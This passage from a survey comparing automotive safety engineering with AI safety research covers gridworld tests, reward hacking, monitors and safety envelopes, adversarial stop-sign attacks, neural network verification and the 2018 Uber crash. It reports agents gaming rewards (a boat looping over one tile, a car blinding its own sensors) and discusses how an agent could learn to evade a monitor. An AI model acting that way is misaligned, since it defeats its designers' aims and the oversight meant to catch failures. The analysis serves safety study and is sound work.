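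One framework they discussed is KWIK ("knows what it knows"). The system keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only if they all make the same prediction. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol, and a person supplies the answer. In the parable, "Soviet tanks are the ones of a certain shape" and "Soviet tanks are the ones in bright pictures" both fit the data. They make different predictions for an American tank in sunshine, so a person labels the picture, which rules out the brightness hypothesis.

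In the simplest version, the system starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is exactly right, and the person never makes a mistake. Every question eliminates at least one wrong hypothesis, so a system with 1,000 hypotheses asks at most 999 questions and never gives a wrong answer. This is a much stronger guarantee than a low error rate, and it doesn't require future data to resemble past data.

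The guarantee no longer holds if the right hypothesis is missing from the list, because the remaining ones may all agree on a wrong answer. Efficient KWIK methods also existed only for simple kinds of hypothesis, not for neural networks with millions of parameters. Deep ensembles apply a similar idea by comparing a handful of neural networks, but without the guarantee. Waiting for a person to answer is also impractical when a car must brake within a second.

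Taylor and colleagues found conformal prediction inadequate for their purpose because it allows a fixed share of errors, and they were concerned with cases where a single error could be very harmful. They also pointed out that using a system can change the data it receives. In their example, the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones.

### Robustness and specification

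*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a test suite from DeepMind, separated distributional shift from the problem of giving an agent the wrong goal. Its worlds are grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which measures what the designers want and is hidden from the agent. If the two functions are identical, the agent has the right goal but something makes it hard to achieve, and the paper calls this a robustness problem. If they differ, the paper calls it a specification problem.

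Leike and colleagues' world for distributional shift has a lake of lava with a bridge over it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. After training, they moved the bridge up or down by one cell. Agents trained with Rainbow and A2C, two leading learning methods of the time, then averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole test. An agent could cope with the shift by sensing where the lava is, or by learning a path that stays well away from it. Leike and colleagues deliberately did not train the agents on many different bridges, because a new bridge would then not have been a real shift. Carmakers have the opposite aim, since they would want training to cover every road.

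In one of the specification worlds, an agent is supposed to steer a boat around a track. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The performance function counts progress around the track, but the agents learned to move back and forth over one tile, which earned as much reward as racing. In another world, the agent gets points for tomato plants that appear watered. The agents learned to stand where a bucket covered their heads, which made every plant look watered.

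Leike and colleagues argued that specification problems probably deserved priority. An agent that becomes more robust usually earns more reward, so training encourages robustness, but a faulty reward function gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault. This argument is good for agents that keep learning but weaker for a pedestrian detector that its developers train once and then install in cars, because the detector receives no reward on the road. Even if it did, it would have to make mistakes to learn from them. In one of the robustness worlds, both methods learned to cross an island only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

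Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented the same worlds as text to four language models from 2025, without explaining the goals. Distributional shift was the hardest robustness problem. The best model averaged −6.5 and the worst −54.7, compared with a maximum of about 40. All four nearly solved two of the other robustness problems. The models had not trained on the bridge's original position, so the distributional shift scores probably reflect poor spatial reasoning more than a failure to adapt. One model recognised the lava but misjudged whether it was in line with the gap.

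### Christiano's worst cases

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, set out a stricter requirement in essays from 2016 and 2018. He wanted powerful systems never to fail catastrophically, even on new distributions, and defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. One of his examples was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Such events barely change an average score if they are rare enough, so he judged a learning method by both the probability of a catastrophe and the reward earned if none occurs.

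In his scheme, during training someone can judge whether any record of observations and actions, including an invented one, is catastrophic. The system can therefore learn from imagined disasters before it acts in the real world. A record counts as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in plausible circumstances. A car that hits a child who jumps out one metre ahead would presumably not count, because no decision could have prevented the collision.

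Christiano doubted that testers would find every catastrophic failure. He imagined that the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A day of testing would then reach the 16th failure. Koopman and Wagner's million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would reach the 31st in a day if they found failures at the same rate. Christiano therefore wanted to combine adversarial training, in which developers search for failures and train on them, with mathematical verification and methods for inspecting a network's internals. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* later tried the first of these methods on a filter meant to keep injuries out of a text generator's output.

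Christiano was mainly interested in malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to an unintended purpose. He was more optimistic about preventing these than about preventing every kind of mistake. He called other failures benign, a term that would seem strange to a safety engineer because these failures include errors that can kill someone, such as when a detector misses a person lying on the road.

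### Shared ideas and one-way citations

Safety engineers and AI safety researchers had arrived at much the same problem. Varshney wrote about training data from an unknown distribution, while Taylor and colleagues wrote about cases that the training data leave undetermined. Taylor and colleagues considered their technical challenge the same as the one in *Concrete Problems*. Both AI safety agendas drew on Gal and Ghahramani's work on dropout, which safety engineers later used too.

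Engineers read and cited the AI safety agendas. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann took their sub-goal on distributional shift from *Concrete Problems*. Salay and colleagues described Varshney's work as a theoretical analysis of safety and *Concrete Problems* as a pragmatic one. They used Varshney's points about rare cases and error rates, and took their examples of badly designed rewards from *Concrete Problems*.

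In the other direction, none of the 170 references in *Concrete Problems* is to Varshney, Koopman or ISO 26262, although Varshney's paper had come out five months earlier. The text of *AI Safety Gridworlds* doesn't cite Varshney or Koopman either. The AI safety researchers may have known the engineers' work, but these papers give no evidence that it influenced them.

In their section on related efforts, Amodei and colleagues praised researchers in a neighbouring field, cyber-physical systems, for formally verifying the collision avoidance system used by American aircraft. They added that this field had not focused much on modern machine learning, for which formal verification was often not feasible. This was a fair description of formal verification, but it left out the engineers who were already asking how ISO 26262 or a billion hours of driving could apply to a learned component.

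There was at least one attempt to bring the communities together. In the same month as *Concrete Problems*, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), included the question of how researchers in AI, its applications and assurance could collaborate, and gave an autonomous vehicle driving through roadworks on a rainy night as an example of a hard problem. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, announced 17 technical experts.

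The university also held a technical workshop the day before. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), Dario Amodei spoke in the same session as Claire Le Goues, a software engineering researcher at the university, so AI safety researchers and software specialists did meet. But the nine people listed for that day included no one from a car company, and neither Varshney nor Koopman, so the workshop is weak evidence of contact with engineers who worked on cars.

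### Differences in aim

Safety engineers mostly studied components, such as SMIRK's pedestrian detector, that had a narrow job inside a system people had designed. Taylor and colleagues had much more general systems in mind. In one of their examples, a system plans how to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators would approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not one that fills the world with robotic laboratories and damages the biosphere. An engineer can list the outputs of a pedestrian detector but not every plan that the planning system might produce.

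Safety engineers and AI safety researchers also differed over how much risk to accept. ISO 26262 allows some risk even at ASIL D, where its target for random hardware failures is very low but not zero. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system "makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, and called such guarantees indispensable in safety-critical systems. Engineers who build those systems would not recognise this standard as their own, since no car or aircraft meets it. It makes more sense for a system whose first serious mistake could be impossible to undo.

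The two groups' approaches partly overlapped. Amodei and colleagues asked for statistical assurances about how often failures would happen, which is close to an engineer's failure rate. Later, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addressed how to estimate the probability that a model behaves catastrophically on a particular distribution of inputs. Like the results of road testing, such an estimate applies only to the chosen distribution.

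Engineers usually took the goal as given. SMIRK's developers knew when it should brake, and the difficulty was making it do so. Amodei and colleagues also considered goals that are wrong. If the designers of the cleaning robot reward it for seeing no mess, it could earn the full reward by closing its eyes. If they reward it for using cleaning products, because a cleaner who uses more usually cleans more, it could pour bleach down the drain. Varshney was a partial exception among the engineers, since he objected that a lender's loss function leaves out the harm to families the lender turns down.

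These examples have a different cause from most of the failures engineers studied. SMIRK's weakness with people lying on the road comes from missing data, so more data could help. The boat in the gridworld goes back and forth because this earns reward easily, so further training on the same reward would not help. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models on the gridworlds, the gap between the reward and the designers' real aim widened. Explaining the aim helped only partly. One of the 2025 models went from −9 to 22 points on the boat's real objective once it was told to complete laps, but another scored 48 without an explanation.

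In Varshney's terms, training on a bad reward may involve little epistemic uncertainty about the world. The designers have specified the wrong reward, and an estimate of the agent's uncertainty might not reveal that mistake.

### Reward hacking under ISO 26262

Amodei and colleagues used the term "reward hacking" for cases where an agent earns its reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. Salay and colleagues gave the example of an autonomous vehicle that is penalised for driving too close to others and learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. They acknowledged that such hazards might be unique to machine learning, but argued that the hazards can be traced to faults, in this case in the reward function, and therefore fit the existing guidelines of ISO 26262.

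ISO 26262's definition of a hazard requires malfunctioning behaviour, which is judged against the system's intended design, not its reward function. Salay and colleagues are therefore right that a car that learns to blind its own sensors fits the definition, because nobody intended it to do so. This holds even though training rewarded the behaviour and, as Amodei and colleagues observed, a loophole in the reward is "not a bug" from the agent's point of view.

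Their conclusion is harder to accept as a claim about the standard's methods. Engineers can trace an accident to a bad reward function afterwards, but the standard requires them to find the fault beforehand. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with a rule that subtracts a point for every second the measured gap is under two metres. Using the measured gap is a fault only because the agent can affect the measurement.

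It is also unclear what a reward function without faults would look like. Leike and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to write one for any reasonably complex real-world task. Amodei and colleagues traced the problem to general causes, such as agents observing the world only through imperfect sensors. If every reward function has some fault of this kind, an assessor must judge which faults an agent could exploit, and the standard provides no method for doing so.

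Optimisation can also make an exposure rating unsafe if the rating is based on how people drive and the agent chooses its own situations. Suppose a car's sensors fail to measure the gap to a lorry only when the car drives in one unusual position beside it. Human drivers are hardly ever in that position, so engineers might rate the exposure E1, which gives ASIL A for a hazard with the highest severity and the lowest controllability. An agent that avoids penalties in that position could learn to spend much of its time there. The exposure would then be E4 and the hazard ASIL D, although the sensors, roads and lorries had not changed.

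Salay and Czarnecki did not pursue the question in their later assessment. It covered only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers. That scope was reasonable for pedestrian detectors, but it left open how to assess a reinforcement learning agent that drives the car.

### Safety envelopes and hard-coded safeguards

An engineer might reply that a monitor would stop the car from getting too close, whatever the agent had learned. Koopman and Wagner relied on this approach. Salay and colleagues also recommended a safety envelope, citing a 2002 paper on safe reinforcement learning.

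Amodei and colleagues had doubts about such safeguards. They described a robot helicopter programmed to gain height whenever it gets too close to the ground, overriding whatever it has learned. They accepted that this works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. They thought it unlikely that anyone could program a safeguard against every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

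This objection applies more to a list of failures than to an envelope. Suppose the helicopter is descending at 5 metres per second, takes one second to respond and then slows by 2.5 metres per second every second. It descends 5 metres before it responds and another 5 before it stops, so it must start to recover at a height of at least 10 metres. The rule works whether the descent comes from a bad sensor, a gust of wind or a strange habit learned in training, even if the designers thought of none of these. Koopman and Wagner's monitor has the same advantage, because it brakes for an obstacle ahead without diagnosing what the actuator did wrong.

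The designers do have to know which outcomes are bad and be able to measure how close the system is to them. Both are easy for a helicopter near the ground. A car can do harm in more ways, but avoiding collisions and staying on the road prevent many of them. An office robot can break a vase, put a wet mop in an electrical socket or throw away something valuable, and no single distance measures the danger of all three. The objection is therefore strongest for general agents, the main concern of Amodei and colleagues, and weaker for cars.

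*Concrete Problems* includes proposals that resemble Koopman and Wagner's design. One is to let a quadcopter explore freely while it is high enough for a person or another program to rescue it. Another is to allow only actions that a trusted backup policy could recover from. Amodei and colleagues also suggested that a small and highly reliable "core" agent might keep the rest of a system behaving reasonably. They presented these ideas as research directions, while Koopman and Wagner wanted something engineers could certify.

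Reward hacking adds a requirement that the engineers' design does not state, which is that the agent and the monitor must still fail independently after training. If the agent loses reward whenever the monitor intervenes, it may learn to avoid danger, but it may also learn to avoid detection. A monitor that shares the agent's sensors could then fail in the situations the agent has learned to seek out. The usual calculation for independent failures would no longer apply, even if it had been valid before training. Separate sensors would help if the agent cannot influence them, as would leaving the monitor's interventions out of the reward.

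Koopman and Wagner could also keep the list of dangers short by limiting where the car drives. Salay and colleagues wanted to limit machine learning to individual components rather than use it end-to-end. Amodei and colleagues expected a trend towards end-to-end and fully autonomous systems, and believed that case-by-case rules would not be enough for them. Engineers can enforce limits on a particular car's design and use, but they cannot count on every developer of a more general agent to accept similar limits.

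## From 2013 to 2026, adversarial examples as hazard and as attack

Salay and colleagues worried about a vehicle that learns to exploit weaknesses in its own sensors. People can look for such weaknesses too, and in neural networks they are easy to find. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image *x* that a network *f* classified correctly, chose a wrong label *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* that would produce it:

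minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

The 2013 paper "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used the term adversarial examples for images altered to make a network misclassify them. It reported finding one for every image tried, in every network studied, with changes that people could hardly see. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich.

These images were neither the faults nor the rare events that safety engineers mostly planned for. Szegedy and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every digit in its training set, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, so a test with random noise would have missed the problem. Koopman and Wagner's calculation of test hours also treats failures as random. If a harmful pattern appears by chance once in a trillion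 images, a test fleet will probably never encounter it, but someone who knows the pattern can print it and put it up at a junction.

The discovery also made redundancy a less reliable safeguard, because images made to fool one network often fooled others, including some trained on entirely different examples. In tests of six classifiers that read digits, between 2 and 87 percent of the images altered to fool one also fooled another, depending on the pair. Such images could defeat the pair of differently trained detectors that Salay and colleagues had suggested, although the pair would still catch many attacks aimed at only one detector.

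### The bounded-perturbation test

Robustness in this section mostly means that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change a correct answer. The usual test sets a limit ε on the size of the change δ and looks for the change that most increases the loss *L*:

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The result is the share of test images that the network gets wrong after this change:

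adversarial error = E[1(f(x + δ*) ≠ y)]

The term 1(…) equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Researchers often measure ‖δ‖ by the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 lets every pixel become up to 8 levels lighter or darker.

Finding the worst change exactly is usually too hard, so testers rely on an approximate search. Suppose a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 unaltered images, and the search finds changes that make it misclassify another 300. The adversarial error is at least 35 percent, but it could be much higher if the search missed many such changes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 proposed defences that had looked successful until other researchers searched harder.

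In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out that linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values, have the same weakness. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score adds 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10 to it. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and typically move the score by only about 0.03.

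### Wrong features, security threat or worst case

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy concluded that even accurate classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts". Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann also used adversarial examples to find faults in what a network had learned, in their sub-goal G4 on uniform behaviour. They thought it unclear whether such inputs would occur naturally or whether anyone would exploit them, but valued them as evidence that a network had given some feature the wrong importance. Testers can then use adversarial examples as a diagnostic tool, and the remedy is better training. Szegedy and colleagues got the error of a digit classifier below 1.2 percent by training it partly on adversarial examples, compared with about 1.3 percent for carefully applied dropout. The conclusion that classifiers don't learn the true concepts is less secure, because Gilmer and colleagues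 noted that small changes can also fool people who have little time to look, and nobody takes those mistakes as evidence that people lack the concepts.

Other researchers worried about security. An attacker without access to a car's software can still put stickers on a road sign. Testers therefore have to consider what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and repeat the test as attackers adapt. It does not matter how often the altered sign would occur by chance. The size of the change matters only if it makes the attack harder to carry out or easier to notice.

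The test can also serve as a proxy for worst-case failure when there is no attacker. If a network gives the right answer for every change up to ε, it also does so for any camera noise within that limit, however the noise is distributed. Varshney's maximum over unknown conditions and Christiano's wider demand that systems never fail catastrophically follow the same logic. A random sample is not enough for this assurance, so a tester has to search the whole set of changes or prove something about it. The assurance also covers only changes within the set. Gilmer and colleagues observed that moving an image one pixel sideways, which people barely notice, is usually a large change by these measures. An image of a person lying on the road is much further from any training image of someone standing.

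### Stop signs seen from a moving car

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that these attacks would not work on a moving car, because the car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs with three methods, printed them, and photographed the prints from two distances. A standard object detector called YOLO then found these shares of the signs:

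| Printed signs | At 0.5 metres | At 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in a single step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by searching for a minimal change | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres, the alterations made no visible difference. Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera behind the windscreen. The detector rarely misclassified the altered signs, though it labelled one a sports ball in two frames. Lu and colleagues suggested that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames.

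The results at 1.5 metres are weak evidence, because the detector also missed 72 percent of the unaltered signs at that distance. Distance also did not always help. When the researchers altered signs to fool a separate sign classifier, YOLO found only 7 percent of one group at 1.5 metres, compared with 30 percent of the unaltered signs. They did not design any of the alterations to work from several distances at once.

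Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, did design for this. They looked for one set of markings that would fool a classifier across many photographs of a sign from different distances and angles and in different light. They tested two sign classifiers, one trained on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. In the driving tests, they approached from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images in which the network read a stop sign as a particular speed limit sign.

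| Alteration | Classifier | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 67% | Not reported |
| Abstract black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

With error rates this high, a majority vote would confirm the wrong sign.

However, Eykholt and colleagues had cropped every image to the sign by hand. With less exact, partly random crops, one classifier classified the sign with abstract stickers as the intended speed limit in 70 percent of images, and the other did so in 60 percent. The first still failed to recognise a stop sign in 90 percent of images, and the second in 100 percent.

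Lu and colleagues replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster RCNN on the same photographs and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A classifier receives a neatly cropped picture, here only 32 by 32 pixels, whereas a detector must first find the sign, places its boxes inexactly and can use the surroundings. They wrote that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

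Two months later, three of the same four researchers produced such patterns in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They fooled both YOLO and Faster RCNN, including with physical objects, although the changes had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues also extended their method to YOLO. However, no car braked or steered based on a detector's output in any of these experiments.

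Later tests on commercial products came closer to answering that question. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that some published attacks worked every time against certain functions of commercial systems, but that overall success rates were much lower than expected, probably in part because these systems commonly have a spatial memory for signs. If a car remembers a stop sign after detecting it once, an attacker has to hide the sign in almost every frame. The same memory could help an attacker who wants the car to register a false sign, since a brief success might be enough.

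### Gilmer's objection

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that attackers would try to fool machine learning systems but doubted that they would limit themselves to tiny changes. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input that nobody could distinguish from the original, and did not find a convincing one. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it over. Either method takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs blow over in storms, so a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

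They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker presents unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes made networks less accurate on ordinary images, and therefore more vulnerable to this attack. The leading defence for handwritten digits failed completely when they altered the background around each digit, although the digit remained easy to read. When they instead drew a random line across the image, half of the attacks succeeded within six attempts.

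Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this. He thought the amount of error mattered less than whether attackers could find an error easily, repeat it and use it against many models. The choice of model should then depend on how often attackers are likely to be present. Suppose a defence raises the ordinary error rate by 4 percentage points and lowers the error rate under attack by 50 points. It reduces total errors only if attacks make up more than 4/(4 + 50), or 7.4 percent, of cases. For one real defence, the paper gives a threshold of 7.1 percent.

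Gilmer's objection is strong against research that justifies studying tiny changes on security grounds. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore altered signs. A fallen sign affects one junction and people soon notice it, whereas a pattern that looks like graffiti could stay up for months and work on every car with the same software. The objection also doesn't apply to using adversarial examples as a diagnostic, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged.

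### Proofs about aircraft advice

Since a failed search does not prove that a network is robust, some researchers turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has a stated property. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied it to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An earlier design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Its developers had explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes.

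Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification methods had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

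To prove a property, the engineers write its opposite as a set of inequalities and ask the software for an input that satisfies them. If none exists, the property holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the stated range. This is hard because each network has 300 ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once the engineers know which ReLUs are doing which, the problem is linear and easy to solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

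Reluplex first solves the linear part and lets some ReLUs temporarily have outputs that do not match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one by one. Only when a ReLU has needed repair five times does it examine the positive and negative cases separately. Often, after it had done this for about a tenth of the ReLUs, the rest no longer needed splitting. Some of the results were:

| Property | Result | Total time |
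|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for one network | 5.4 hours |
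| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer in time for one network | Not reported |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | False for one network | 11 hours |

The false result was useful because it confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations and that the developers could correct by retraining. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and it was false for 35 networks. This behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The fault was in the property as written, which a proof alone cannot reveal.

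Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so they could not fully guarantee that rounding had never affected a result. Their proofs also covered only properties of the advice and did not show that aircraft following it would avoid a collision.

### Why such proofs do not specify a pedestrian

Engineers can express "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as limits on distance and angle, but nobody can express "there is a pedestrian in this image" as limits on pixel values. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, considered this the main difficulty with image classification and proved a narrower property. The user chooses one image, a region of similar images around it, and the kinds of change to consider, such as scratches or different lighting. The network's classification of that image counts as safe if it stays the same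 under every such change within the region.

Their software divides the region into steps so that it can check every combination. They demonstrated it on a small two-input network that classified points as above or below a curve. When they checked one point and eight points around it, all nine got the same answer, although the region contained points that the network classified differently. Smaller steps reveal such points, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Checking two values in each of 30 dimensions takes about a billion combinations. Treating the dimensions as three independent groups of ten reduces this to 3,072, but the result then depends on the groups being independent.

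Reluplex can prove the same kind of local robustness, where every input within δ of a chosen point gets the same answer. For one ACAS Xu input, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 4 hours for δ = 0.1. For another input, the network was robust for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05.

A local proof is a special case of Salay and Czarnecki's partial specifications, which list changes that should not affect the output. It does not define what a pedestrian is. If the network has missed the woman in the unusual coat, a proof of robustness around her picture would show only that the network also misses her in every slightly different picture. Developers could repeat the proof for 10,000 correctly classified images, but a new photograph of a child in a raincoat would almost certainly lie outside all 10,000 regions. Larger regions would not solve this, because they would eventually include images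 that should get a different answer. The share of test images with a successful proof is useful, but it describes only those images.

### Attacks and proofs in 2025 and 2026

Perception networks are still vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) reviewed a decade of attacks and defences and described the risk to automated driving as huge. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes a general case about convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. The tests on commercial sign recognition are more reassuring, but the protection seems to come partly from the system around the network.

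Verification tools have improved considerably since 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven of them in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The benchmarks still included the ACAS Xu networks, along with image classifiers such as VGG-16. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which discouraged guessing.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the values throughout a network. For example, if a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0 and 3. If the score for "pedestrian" is at least 2 and every other score is at most 1.5, the bounds prove that the network classifies every input in the region as a pedestrian. If the ranges overlap, the software divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. α,β-CROWN can handle convolutional networks and transformers.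 *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the older method to convolutional networks. Another competitor, NNV, has an option for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Kaulen and colleagues nevertheless call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Verification gives a yes or no answer, and *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) questions whether that is enough when some violations are only marginally unsafe and others could be severe. Time is also a constraint. In one of the competition's examples, a tool has up to 3.6 minutes for each case, which might be a single image with a single value of ε. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour, and checking them all at 3.6 minutes each would take 90 days.

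## From 2018 to 2026, new standards for learned components

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software, with one operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes the software's record of the last six seconds before the impact.

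### The Uber crash

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software then reclassified her again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
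| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. It also predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes and that unknown objects would stay still. It therefore registered a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none of which appeared to be crossing.

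The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for the first second of an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and it did not warn the operator when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

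The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test, and federal policy only invited them to submit a safety assessment, which did not need approval.

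### What a better classifier would have changed

The crash would probably have been prevented if the classifier had steadily recognised the victim as a pedestrian. Uber's software was not designed to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, but it could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian. Within Uber's limits on braking, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so the software had to predict the collision a little over two seconds before impact, by which time it had been detecting the victim for more than three seconds.

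Better tracking might have been enough, even without better classification. If the software had kept her previous positions, it could have calculated that something was moving into the car's lane, whatever it was. Salay and Czarnecki similarly observed in 2018 that a car can often avoid an obstacle without identifying it. Uber later changed the software to keep previous positions and to expect people to cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation does not show which change mattered most.

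A robust classifier would not have fixed the braking design. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking within Uber's limits as soon as the software registered the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 30. After the crash, Uber let the brakes build up force four times as fast, a change that would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her walk and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Left on, Volvo's system would have been something close to the independent monitor that Koopman and Wagner had proposed two years earlier.

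Test driving had not exposed the problem in time, even though Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks. The software reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. As in the Florida crash of 2016, someone died although nothing had malfunctioned in the sense of ISO 26262.

### ISO 21448 and its four areas

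The second edition of ISO 26262 came out later in 2018 and still covered only malfunctions. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, illustrate this limit with potholes. If the description of a car's intended function includes slowing down for potholes, a car that fails to slow has malfunctioned. If the description omits potholes, the same behavior doesn't count as a malfunction, and the engineers derive no safety requirement about them. Werling, an engineer at BMW, and his colleagues see a bigger obstacle in the standard's expectation that developers fix every error they find, which is impossible for a pedestrian detector.

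ISO filled the gap with a separate document, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The preliminary version (2019) had 54 pages, and the full standard (2022) has 181. The standard covers harm from functional insufficiencies and from foreseeable misuse, but not cyberattacks. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes two types of functional insufficiency, incomplete requirements and technical limitations, either of which can become dangerous under a "triggering condition".

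The Uber crash involved both. The software's designers had not required it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks, and its classification was unstable. The triggering condition was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The standard applies to series production vehicles, though, so strictly speaking it would not cover a test car like Uber's.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

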